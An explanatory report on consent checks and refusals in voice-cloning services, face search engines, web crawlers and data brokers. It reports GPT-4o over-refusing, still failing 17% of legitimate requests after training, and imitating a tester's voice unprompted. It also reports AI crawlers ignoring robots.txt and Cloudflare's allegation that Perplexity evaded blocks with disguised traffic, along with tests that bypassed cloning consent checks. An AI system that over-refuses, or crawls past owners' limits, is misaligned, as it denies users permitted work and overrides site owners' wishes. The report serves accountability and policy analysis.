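| ElevenLabs | Tick box | Cloned | $5 payment |
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick box or similar declaration | Cloned | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording made on the spot | Passed by playing audio from a computer | $1 payment |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Somewhat effective | Name, email or both |

Brookman counts four products that cloned the voice easily, while NBC Miami counts five with safeguards that were easy to bypass, because it includes Resemble AI. Resemble AI and Descript both required a recording of the speaker, but existing audio passed Resemble AI's check, while Descript required a particular statement that the employee had presumably never made in public.

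Descript's check came closest to holding up, since a consumer group had difficulty getting round it. But that was a single test, not a sustained attack by people with money at stake. Descript also knew very little about its users, while ElevenLabs took a payment but didn't check consent, so neither company combined the two safeguards. A fraudster whom Descript turned away could also have used any of the other five companies.

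An earlier survey, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, examined eight tools in June 2024, including four of the same products, and similarly found that most made little or no effort to check consent.

### What the companies changed

When the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify in 2026, the service had added a second step to its tick box, asking users to record a set script. According to the complaint, which law students at UCLA prepared, the software never checked whether the recording matched the script, and users could upload an existing file instead. Without being blocked, the testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and had cloned and ready-made voices read out messages from known scams, such as a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild in jail.

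The complaint is an advocate's document, and Speechify may dispute it. It probably goes too far in alleging that users leave no digital trail to a real person because sign-up takes only an email address. It also says that cloning requires a paid plan, advertised at $19 a month but billed annually at $228, and a payment usually leaves a trail, though the complaint alleges that users can get round some of the paywalls. The finding about the script is simpler and more damaging. A consent sentence works only if someone or something checks the words. Otherwise, it reassures the public without doing as much to protect them.

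ElevenLabs describes much bigger changes in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), including a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. A new script each time improves on a fixed one because nobody can prepare the recording in advance. A forger would need software that changes a voice in real time, which Brookman told the senators already exists.

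It is less clear who has to pass this test, because ElevenLabs's safety page mentions technological verification only for professional clones. If instant clones are exempt, the gap that Consumer Reports found in 2025 is still partly open. The company also lists automatic screening for scams, tracing of audio to accounts, and a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, but gives no figures on how well any of them works.

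### How much fraud uses a cloned voice?

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC figures in the complaint. Losses reported to the FBI from scammers posing as government officials roughly doubled in two years, from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million. These totals cover impersonation by any method, including emails, text messages and callers using their own voices, so they don't measure the share that involved voice clones. NBC Miami noted in 2025 that there was little research on how often voice scams use AI.

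Victims' accounts don't settle whether a voice was cloned either. A Consumer Reports member with more than sixty years in law enforcement and intelligence work fell for a caller who sounded very much like his nephew. The voice may have been cloned, but people fell for calls from supposed grandchildren long before cloning existed, often when the line was bad and the caller was sobbing.

The evidence is much stronger in some cases, such as the Biden robocall, whose organiser admitted to it. These cases show that the harm is real, but not how large it is. Without a count of cloned calls, nobody can tell whether better consent checks have reduced their number.

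### OpenAI's short menu

OpenAI, by contrast, didn't offer voice cloning to the public. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but gave access only to a small group of partners. They had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they couldn't let their own users make clones. OpenAI also urged others to prepare for the technology, for example by ending the use of voices to verify bank customers' identities, as Biometric Update reported. Restricting access kept one good model from fraudsters, but at the time anyone could clone a voice with ElevenLabs for $5 a month.

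A few months later OpenAI applied the same caution to GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations. The model could imitate people's voices, and sometimes did so by accident. In one test it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes two safeguards. The company trained the model to use only a few preset voices, made with actors. A separate program checked the output as the model produced it, and ended the conversation if the voice didn't match the chosen preset.

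In OpenAI's tests, the program caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages. These percentages would be lower in everyday use, where such departures are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that the program cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

The program had an easy task because it only had to decide whether the audio matched a known voice, whatever the user intended. In a harder task from the same document, the model had to refuse to identify a speaker from a recording but still name the source of a famous quotation. Training raised correct refusals from 83% to 98%, but the model still failed to comply with 17% of the legitimate requests.

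Preset voices avoid most of that judgement, but they also rule out every honest use of cloning. Disputes about likeness can also still arise. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset called Sky after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, although OpenAI said that it had hired a different actor. All the figures on the output check come from OpenAI, so there is no outside evidence that it worked.

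### What customers can clone now

By October 2026, OpenAI had begun letting eligible business customers clone up to twenty voices each from recordings. The speaker must read a fixed consent sentence, available in sixteen languages, and the request fails if they change any of the wording. Their voice must also match the sample.

Any API customer can now also create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, but it can't check for consent because there is no recording. Someone could still describe a real person's accent, pitch and hoarseness without naming them, though the result would probably be a rough likeness at best.

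Other companies use similar consent checks. Microsoft requires the speaker to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes it harder to reuse a consent recording for another customer. xAI checks a spoken phrase as the user reads it, then compares the voices. It tells customers that "you can't clone someone else's voice", but this claim needs independent testing.

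According to xAI's documentation page *Custom Voices*, customers can make thirty voice clones for free on the company's website, but only those with an enterprise contract can make them through the API. The service is available throughout the United States except in Illinois. The page doesn't explain the exception, but the most likely reason is an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their voiceprints without written consent.

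### Where a refused user can go

People who run a voice-cloning model on their own computer face no consent check. In May 2025, two months after the Consumer Reports test, Resemble AI released Chatterbox, a free open-weight model that clones a voice from a few seconds of audio. The company asked users of its website for a live recording, but Chatterbox had no such requirement. In a listening test that the company publicised, most listeners preferred Chatterbox's speech to ElevenLabs's. Chatterbox puts a hidden mark in its audio, but anyone who runs the model can remove that step.

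Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", software that unlocks cloning only after the speaker has explicitly agreed. The same problem limits this proposal. Hugging Face hosts many open-weight models, and a gate would work only when people use them on a company's website.

There is some evidence of misuse at this end of the market. Microsoft published an open-weight speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and disabled the model's code page within weeks, saying people had used the tool in ways it hadn't intended. Copies remained online. Microsoft gave no figures, and the episode doesn't show that other services had turned the misusers away.

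Brookman told the Senate that scammers mostly use commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. If so, company checks could still stop many people who can't or won't install a model. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to the journalist Thomas Claburn that open-source cloning complicates the problem, but she still wanted companies to check. That seems right for casual misuse, but an organised fraud ring needs only one member who can install the software, and can then use it for thousands of calls.

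Consent checks, like other refusals, do more good when every company makes them. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a push in that direction. The group asked the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals and state attorneys general to investigate the cloning apps.

### Face recognition for approved customers

Some providers screen customers instead of individual requests. In June 2022 Microsoft restricted access to face recognition on Azure, its cloud service. New customers had to apply and describe their intended use before they could match one face against others, and existing customers had a year to do the same. Anyone could still use the simpler tool for detecting faces in a picture. Microsoft also withdrew features that estimated a person's age, gender or emotions, but kept them available for Seeing AI, its app for blind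 people.

An approval process gives the provider information that no single photograph contains. A bank can explain once that it wants to compare customers with their passports, so Microsoft doesn't have to guess this from millions of pictures. Two students proposing to identify strangers on trains would presumably have been turned down. Applicants can lie, but an established company that does so risks losing its contract. The burden of applying falls mostly on small developers, who may have a good idea but no legal department.

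Someone building a face search engine doesn't need Azure. In *Protego*, a study of ways to protect photographs from face search, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) assumed that such a person would use free models, partly because Azure requires manual approval. They tested ten of these models on two collections of celebrity photographs, one with about 41,000 entries. For a person with 25 pictures in the database, for example, they searched with another photograph of that person and counted how many of the top 25 results showed the same person. The best model got 97% right on both collections, while the weakest got only about half right.

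Those scores come from small databases of famous people, and searching billions of pictures is harder. The report also assumes what builders would do, without a record of what any of them did. Still, the free models are good enough to make Azure's approval rule easy to avoid. The rule keeps Microsoft from serving customers it distrusts, but it probably stops few of them from recognising faces.

The photographs are much harder to replace than the model. A face recognition model can only compare a face with photographs its user already has, and neither Azure nor a free model download supplies a photograph of the stranger on the platform from a page that names them. PimEyes could find one because it had already collected enough images from the web.

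## Can the finished application refuse?

The owner of PimEyes knows more about what customers want than a camera maker or a language model's developer does, because everyone who uploads a face to the site wants to find other pictures of that face. The upload doesn't show whose face it is, or whether that person agreed to the search. But PimEyes could ask for proof, as some voice cloning companies do.

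### From a face to a list of links

A face search engine does most of its work before anyone searches. It visits public web pages, copies the pictures and looks for faces in them. A neural network then turns each face into a set of numbers called a faceprint. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers even if the lighting, hairstyle or angle has changed. The engine stores every faceprint in an index with the address of the page where the picture appeared.

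When a customer uploads a photograph, the same network computes its faceprint, and the software finds the closest faceprints in the index. It can measure closeness with the same formula that voice cloning companies use for voiceprints. The customer sees the matching pictures and can follow links to the pages they came from. The index doesn't need to contain names, because the linked pages often include them.

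Giorgi Gobronidze, the head of PimEyes, said in 2022 that its index held at most about 2.1 billion faces, according to Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, a guide for investigators. IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023) gave a figure of nearly 3 billion. If each faceprint had 2,048 numbers, the length Meta chose for its glasses, and each number took four bytes, 3 billion faceprints would need about 25 terabytes. A few hard disks can hold that much, which helps explain how small companies can run such a service.

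A larger index also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million (a hypothetical rate), a search of 3 billion faces would return about 3,000 wrong people, and somebody would have to sort through them. Michigan Public (2023) published the results of a PimEyes search that included pictures of other people. In Bellingcat's tests, PimEyes often coped with poor pictures and did fairly well with faces seen from the side, but struggled with masks.

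### A rule without a check

PimEyes once advertised that customers could search for anyone's face, according to ID Tech Wire, but later told them to search only for their own. In a letter to the company's owner, Gobronidze, US Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) quoted its terms: "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited." Gobronidze has also described a looser rule that lets customers search for people who have consented, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*.

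Nothing on the site enforced either version of the rule when CNN looked into it for ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*. PimEyes told CNN that it couldn't verify who was searching for a given face, but it didn't ask users to identify themselves. Some people have openly broken the rule to identify rioters who stormed the US Capitol in 2021, and journalists used the site to look for Daniela Klette, a suspected German terrorist who had long been in hiding. Blackburn wrote to Gobronidze because activists had used PimEyes to help name at least 20 officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

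PimEyes replied that its users agree to search only for themselves. In October, Blackburn (2025) wrote again to ask how the company verified this.

The company is stricter about payment, and doesn't accept a ticked box as proof of it. A customer's first ten searches show matching pictures for free, but only subscribers can open the pages behind them. Bellingcat found a partial workaround. Each free result shows the start of the page's address, which is sometimes enough to find the page with an ordinary search engine.

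PimEyes could also check faces by asking customers to switch on a camera and turn their heads, then comparing the live face with the uploaded photograph. Its software already compares faces, so this would take little new technology. Some people would try to fool the check with face-swapping software, and honest customers might not want to give PimEyes another picture. But a stalker with a snapshot of a stranger would meet a real obstacle for the first time. PimEyes already requires an identity document from people who want to be removed from its results, as Blackburn pointed out, but not from people who want to search.

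A strict check would also block some useful searches, such as the one for Klette, or one by somebody who suspects that a dating profile uses stolen photographs. PimEyes could partly solve this with a separate service it already runs, OSINT by PimEyes, which it describes as an invitation-only platform for verified organisations such as police forces and banks. It could send journalists there and reserve the public site for people looking for themselves, though the person checking a dating profile would still be blocked.

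### Children's faces and opt-outs

In October 2023, PimEyes began refusing searches for children. Gobronidze said it had already deleted 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of this kind, so the company could find some misuse when it looked.

The block relies on software that estimates age from the uploaded picture. The New York Times tested the block soon after its launch with an old photograph of the child actors Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen. PimEyes refused to search for the twin facing the camera but accepted the one in profile, and returned dozens of pictures of her as a child. Gobronidze acknowledged that the software was also less accurate with teenagers. PimEyes may have improved the block since.

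Adults can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results. The opt-out seemed to protect the reporter Joseph Cox from I-XRAY, but it did much less for a woman who had opted out weeks before The New York Times searched for her face in 2022. The search still found about 100 results. Gobronidze explained that an opt-out removes only pictures that closely resemble the one submitted, so people may need to repeat it with several photographs.

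A gap between two thresholds could produce this result. Suppose PimEyes shows a customer every face with a similarity above 0.6, but an opt-out hides only those above 0.8 (both numbers are invented). A picture taken from another angle might score 0.7 and still appear. Using the lower threshold for opt-outs would close the gap but also hide some people who merely look similar.

Opting out also means trusting PimEyes with more information. A Washington Post columnist had to hand over a selfie and a driver's licence, according to Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?*. The *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) from the Cook County State's Attorney, the prosecutor for the Chicago area, reports that PimEyes's opt-out page told people to leave their name visible on the document, while its privacy policy told them to cover everything except the photograph. The alert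 recommends covering the name.

### Blocked in Illinois, unlawful in Hamburg

The same prosecutor's office tested another PimEyes refusal. Illinois's strict law on voiceprints, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, also covers faceprints. In April 2023, PimEyes' privacy policy stated that the company offered no services in Illinois or for Illinois residents, and that it had taken all possible technical measures to block data linked to them. Later that month, staff opened the site on a computer and a phone in Illinois, searched for three local public figures and one private citizen, all Illinois residents, and found all four.

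The block on users failed even though the staff did nothing to disguise their location. Removing residents from the index would be harder than blocking users, because a faceprint doesn't show where someone lives. According to the alert, PimEyes may have broken the law, which is a more cautious claim than a court's finding would be.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify people without their explicit consent. Someone complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority took until November 7, 2025 to decide that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered the person's requests to see and delete their data, according to a timeline by PPC Land.

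The authority then sent PimEyes an "information letter" and took no further action. *No action taken against PimEyes*, by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that supported the complaint, explains that the authority considered other measures pointless because the company appeared to be in Dubai and didn't answer enquiries. During the case, PimEyes had also claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. noyb's case log shows that the authority was already arguing in August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision.

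With noyb's support, the complainant sued the authority on April 30, 2026. They argue that the authority could freeze PimEyes's money in Europe, order its European suppliers to delete data, or act against its managing director personally. PimEyes had told Blackburn that it had cooperated fully with authorities and that they had found no violations. It may have meant other authorities, but Hamburg concluded the opposite a week after her second letter.

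### Clearview's approved customers

Clearview AI, an American company, has a similar search engine but sells it mainly to police. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in 2020 that Clearview had earlier given access to investors and their friends, and that one billionaire had used it to identify the man his daughter was having dinner with.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview that year under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to individuals and most private companies anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to public bodies in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to stop giving officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. *We need to talk about facial recognition*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Timothy Lee in Understanding AI, notes that an Illinois law was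 in effect helping to protect the privacy of all Americans.

This limit lets Clearview check each customer once, as Microsoft does for Azure. It also has more force than PimEyes' terms, because the ACLU could take Clearview back to court for breaking it.

The settlement doesn't prove that Clearview has complied. I-XRAY's builders used PimEyes, as one would expect if Clearview were turning the public away, but they may never have tried Clearview. The limit also applies only to who holds an account. An officer with an account could look up a former partner, or run a search for someone who isn't allowed to. Austin, Texas, had banned its police from using face recognition, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had asked officers in a neighbouring town to run photographs for them. Clearview's approved customers could pass on its results in the same way.

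### What NameTag could do

NameTag, which WIRED found in the app for Meta's smart glasses, would have compared faces with a much smaller collection stored on the wearer's phone. After WIRED's report of June 4, 2026, the digital rights group EFF examined the app and confirmed the code was there. Another researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face to the app's database by hand. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view, although ordinary users had no way to switch on the recognition.

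Meta had added the core components as early as January, according to Android Authority (2026). Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* reports that past versions of the app had a "Connections" menu that suggested users "remember the people you met".

A small collection makes recognition much easier. At the invented error rate of one in a million, comparing a passer-by with 500 stored faces would produce a wrong match for only about one in 2,000 passers-by. The small collection also means that NameTag, unlike PimEyes, could not have found a stranger's name on the web. But Constantin reported that NameTag stored faces it did not recognise. Someone who passed the same woman every morning could have ended up with her faceprint on their phone without speaking to her. The test with the added face suggests that a determined owner could also have loaded pictures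 of people they had never met, such as the staff of a clinic.

Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told Engadget that the code was only evidence of exploration, that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that Meta was "not building a central face database". The researchers' findings fit the database claim. But the code was already on people's phones, so the claim about shipping is true only of a feature they could use.

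An update on June 5 removed the recognition software, the code for "Person recognized" alerts and the databases for storing faceprints, according to a second EFF post. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's article. It would not tell WIRED whether NameTag would return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

A month later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a similar feature in an interview. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) reports him saying that blind users' top request is to know "who's in the room with me", and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering people. He said the glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met in person, and their details would stay encrypted on the device. The article calls Meta's June denials "blatantly untrue". That seems fair for the denial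 that NameTag existed, but Daniels had openly said that Meta was exploring the idea.

Bosworth's version would not collect the faces of passers-by, which makes it much safer than what the code could do. But the wearer could add someone just by telling the glasses to remember them, whether or not that person agreed. Requiring the person to say yes aloud would fix this, though it would be somewhat awkward at parties.

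Meta has not released the feature, but its research continues. In August, Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reported on a patent for a system that would recognise people at an event and turn video of them into a highlight reel, though companies patent many things they never sell.

| | PimEyes | Clearview AI | NameTag, as found in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
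| Whose faces it searches | People in pictures on public web pages | People in pictures on public web pages | People whose faces are stored on the wearer's phone |
| Who can use it | Anyone, with a subscription for the links | Mainly police and other public bodies | Nobody yet, without altering the app's data |
| What limits its use | Terms of service with no identity check | A court settlement | Meta's decision not to switch it on |
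| Can it lead to a stranger's name? | Often, through the linked pages | Often, through the linked pages | Only if the wearer has added it |

### Does it help when large companies hold back?

The case for relying on companies' own restraint is that it has worked for years. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said of face recognition, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook also experimented with it in the 2010s, but none released a search engine like Clearview's. In 2020 Microsoft and Amazon announced that they would stop letting the police use their face recognition.

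Those companies could have built something much more dangerous than PimEyes. Facebook had photographs of a large share of the world's population, many already labelled with names. PimEyes says it doesn't search social media, although German reporters found social media pictures in its results in 2020. The companies' restraint probably spared many people, even if it only delayed public face search by several years and kept the most complete collection of photographs out of it.

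Lee argued that this restraint could not last, because small companies would do what large ones would not. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said he was no expert in face recognition when he started. He built the product largely from openly published academic research. Ton-That had made no technical breakthrough, so Lee concluded that he succeeded because he had fewer scruples than the leaders of the large companies.

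The market has since moved in the direction Lee expected. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, sent a questionnaire to nine face search services in 2025, and only three answered. According to Bellingcat, the PimEyes rival FaceCheck.ID accepts payment only in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder to connect a search with a person. If PimEyes began checking whose face each customer uploads, some of the customers it turned away would go to these services.

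Large companies' restraint is also partly a response to legal and financial pressure. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to get users' explicit consent for face recognition as part of a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Gizmodo (2026). The company paid another $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over scanning faces in photographs. It shut down face recognition in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints. It may have acted partly on principle, but it also knew from the settlements how expensive keeping the feature could be.

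A leaked Meta memo suggests how the company weighed the same question for its glasses. It proposed launching face recognition during a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would have "their resources focused on other concerns". Three senators still wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the plans in March 2026, according to *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Texas was investigating the glasses by May, as Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* reported. Meta then dropped the code within a day or two of the WIRED story. This kind of restraint depends on outsiders noticing what a company is doing, and they would find it much harder to watch a small company with no fixed address.

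Lee therefore wants a federal law that would ban using face recognition to identify strangers but let people use it to recognise those they already know. A reader of his essay proposed testing whether the user or the company supplies the faces. PimEyes would fail this test, while Bosworth's version of the glasses and software that sorts a family's photographs would pass. The test would need to limit how many faces a user could supply, because otherwise someone could download a large collection and call it their own.

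### Who pays for a refusal?

PimEyes earns money when customers pay to open the links to their matches. It also sells alerts that tell a customer when a new picture of a face appears. This is useful to someone worried about their own photographs, but as Blackburn pointed out, it would be just as useful to a stalker. Other subscriptions help people request the removal of their pictures, so the company can earn from both the person searching for a face and the person whose face it is.

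PimEyes could lose some of this income if it checked that customers search only for themselves. The check would be a minor inconvenience and lose very few sales if nearly all subscribers already obey the rule. But if many don't, the company depends on searches that its own terms prohibit. It has a reason not to find out, and nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers break the rule.

These companies lost relatively little business through the refusals they did make. PimEyes probably lost few subscribers by blocking searches for children, and it avoided much bad publicity. Clearview gave up customers it had mostly not yet won and kept the police, its main market. Meta sells its glasses as cameras, headphones and AI assistants, so it could remove NameTag without losing sales. If PimEyes stopped finding strangers for people, it would have no other product to sell, except perhaps its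 service for verified organisations.

Blackburn asked PimEyes how many accounts it had suspended for targeting officers, and what proportion of misuse it had detected itself. It would be even more useful to know what share of paying customers upload photographs of someone else. PimEyes could estimate this by inviting a random sample of subscribers to take the camera test, though many of those who upload photographs of other people would probably refuse.

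## Can the data source refuse?

PimEyes can search nearly 3 billion faces only because it copied the pictures from other people's websites. I-XRAY then copied some of those pages again to find a name, and got the home address from a people directory. All these sites had a chance to refuse. The people in the pictures had less of a chance, though they could alter their photographs before posting them or ask a directory to delete their entry.

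### Asking bots to stay away

Many websites have a text file called robots.txt, where the owner lists the automated visitors, or bots, that should stay out and the pages they should not open. The owner can ask every bot to stay off the whole site in two lines. The convention dates from 1994 and has no means of enforcement, so it works only if a bot fetches the file, finds the lines that apply to it and follows them.

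Owners have used the file much more since AI chatbots arrived. According to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a large share of the most-used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler by the end of 2023. A small but growing number of sites, though, invite AI crawlers in.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded visits to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days to measure how many bots obey robots.txt. On one busy site they also tried three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The first set a 30-second wait between pages, the second disallowed all but one part of the site, and the third disallowed everything. The university exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines, from the last two versions.

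The score for the waiting rule is the share of page visits that came at least 30 seconds after the previous one. For the other two, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages. The strictest version permitted only robots.txt itself.

| Kind of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Keep to one part | Stay out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers, which study search rankings | 65% | 83% | 64% |
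| AI assistants, which fetch pages for a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers, which mostly collect training text | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Bots of the same kind differed a lot. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed the strictest version completely, while ByteDance's Bytespider, whose owner had not promised to obey, scored 3%. Apple's bot scored 4% even though Apple had promised to obey. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file. Some bots that seemed to disobey may have been impostors using a well-known bot's name. The results come from a single site, and the high scores for waiting mean little because many bots left long gaps between pages before anyone asked them to.

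The last row is the most relevant to I-XRAY. A headless browser is a web browser that a program operates without opening a window, and it usually gives no name that a site owner could list in robots.txt. Someone who writes a small program to look up strangers has no reason to read or obey the file. Robots.txt works best on companies that have a reputation to protect, but even they don't obey it reliably.

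### Slowing bots down and blocking them

A website can also limit how fast each visitor opens pages. At one page every 30 seconds, a company copying a billion pages from a single internet address would need about 950 years. With 10,000 addresses it would need about five weeks, and some firms rent out millions of them. The limit would barely affect I-XRAY, which needed only a few pages for each face.

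Some sites show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Kim and colleagues point out that AI has made these puzzles easy to solve, while they still annoy human visitors. Blocking a bot's address doesn't work for long either, because the bot can return from another one.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, is in a better position because it can compare a bot's behaviour across many of them. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on newly registered sites unless the owner allowed them. Its chief executive said it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots by December. That figure is a limited measure of how well the blocking works, because it comes from the company that sells the blocking, counts repeated attempts by the same bot, and leaves out bots that Cloudflare fails to recognise.

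Cloudflare reported a way round the block in August 2025. It had set up new websites, closed them to all bots and asked Perplexity, an AI search service, about them. Perplexity answered with details from the closed pages. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's named crawler, requests arrived from other addresses, falsely identified as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Whoever was right, a bot that looks like a person using Chrome is hard to block without also blocking people.

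A login wall is a stronger obstacle. If visitors must sign in to see a page, the site can count how many pages each account opens and close the account if the number is suspicious. Scrapers can open fake accounts, but that takes more effort than changing an IP address. A login wall also hides the page from search engines and casual readers, which defeats the purpose of a company's staff page or a local newspaper.

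### What the courts have decided

A login wall also matters in American courts, because it helps determine whether a scraper has agreed to the site's terms. The best-known case began in 2017, when LinkedIn told the company hiQ to stop copying its members' public profiles. hiQ used the profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying pages open to everyone probably doesn't break the federal law against hacking.

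hiQ eventually lost the case, though many people remember it as a victory for scrapers. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

Meta tried the same argument against Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools and scraped data, and lost in January 2024. The judge found that Meta's terms governed people using their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had copied anything while logged in. Meta then dropped the case. A few months later, another judge dismissed X's first complaint against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

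The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke copyright law by getting past robots.txt, as if the file were a lock. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected this, comparing the file to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass. In separate lawsuits, Reddit and Google have accused SerpApi, a company that copies search results, of getting past real technical barriers.

So a site that wants a court's help should put its pages behind a login or another working barrier. This doesn't help most of the pages that I-XRAY read, which were on the open web. A lawsuit would also have been a strange response to two students who copied a few pages. Lawsuits are better suited to companies that copy whole sites and have an address for serving papers.

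### How Clearview got its pictures

Clearview was such a company, and the websites knew about it. When The New York Times described its methods in January 2020, Clearview had collected about 3 billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites, several of which prohibited scraping. Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and Venmo sent letters demanding that it stop. Clearview's founder, Ton-That, answered that the company had a constitutional right to use public information. By 2024 Clearview was advertising a database of more than 50 billion pictures.

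European regulators went further. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million for processing people's faces without a legal basis, and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had obeyed. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the EU total to almost €96 million.

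There is little sign that Clearview has paid. It has no office in the EU and has argued that EU law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying Clearview had ignored the EU authorities. A criminal case could at least make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

Clearview contested a British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision two years later. Wang and colleagues blame the weak enforcement on the lack of agreement between countries. The fines did not get the pictures back, though they may have discouraged European police forces from becoming customers.

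### Leaving a people directory

I-XRAY needed a directory to get from a name to an address. FastPeopleSearch lets people remove their own entry. Nguyen and Ardayfio's guide links to its removal form, to those of CheckThem and Instant Checkmate, and to much longer lists of other sites. Each site has its own form, and someone who misses one can still be found on that site.

The guide has no form for removing the digits of a social security number. The students believed that hackers had stolen these digits from companies and released them, so no site could take them back. They suggested that people freeze their credit to make the number less useful to thieves.

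Few people seem to have used opt-out forms in the past. California requires data brokers (companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly) to report how many requests they get. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that 145 brokers had reported no deletion requests and another 130 fewer than 100.

The brokers bear some responsibility for this. A 2025 investigation by The Markup and CalMatters found 35 that had put a "no-index" instruction on their deletion pages. This is a request that search engines not list a page, much as robots.txt is a request that bots not open one. The brokers were using a data source's refusal to hide the pages where people could ask for their data to be deleted. Twelve soon removed the instruction. In May 2026, eight of the 35 were still hiding their pages, according to CalMatters (2026).

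Some companies will fill in opt-out forms for a fee. Consumer Reports tested seven of these services in 2024 with 32 volunteers and 13 people directories. After four months, the services had removed 35% of the 332 listings the testers had found. The two best services removed about two-thirds, and one of them cost only $20 a year. Volunteers who filled in the forms by hand removed 70%. This is independent evidence that opt-outs work better than nothing, but at that rate a person with ten listings would still have three where a stalker could find the address.

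### One request to every registered broker

California residents can now ask many data brokers at once to delete their information, through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). They prove that they live in the state and then enter identifying details such as their name, email address and phone number. The platform hashes these details, turning them into scrambled codes. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, explains in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) that brokers download the codes, compare them with codes computed from their own records, and delete the information of anyone who matches.

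Brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1, 2026, and a request can take up to 90 days. Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* puts the penalty at $200 a day for each request a broker fails to process. A broker that ignored requests from 600,000 people would in theory owe $120 million a day.

About two months after processing began, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported that over 550,000 people had signed up. At least one broker had deleted information about 99% of them, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70% of them. By late November the agency counted over 600,000 users, about 1.5% of the state's population, with an average of more than 200 deletions each.

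The brokers themselves report the outcome of every request counted in these figures. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy app's blog, points out that a broker that marks a record as deleted may still temporarily keep backup copies, as well as anything the person gave it directly. The agency's count also doesn't distinguish a broker that deleted a full profile from one that held a single phone number.

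Brokers also don't have to delete publicly available information, such as details from public records, and this exception matters more for I-XRAY. FastPeopleSearch compiles its entries partly from public records, so a home address taken from a property register might stay online after a successful request. A directory that has never registered as a broker doesn't receive the request.

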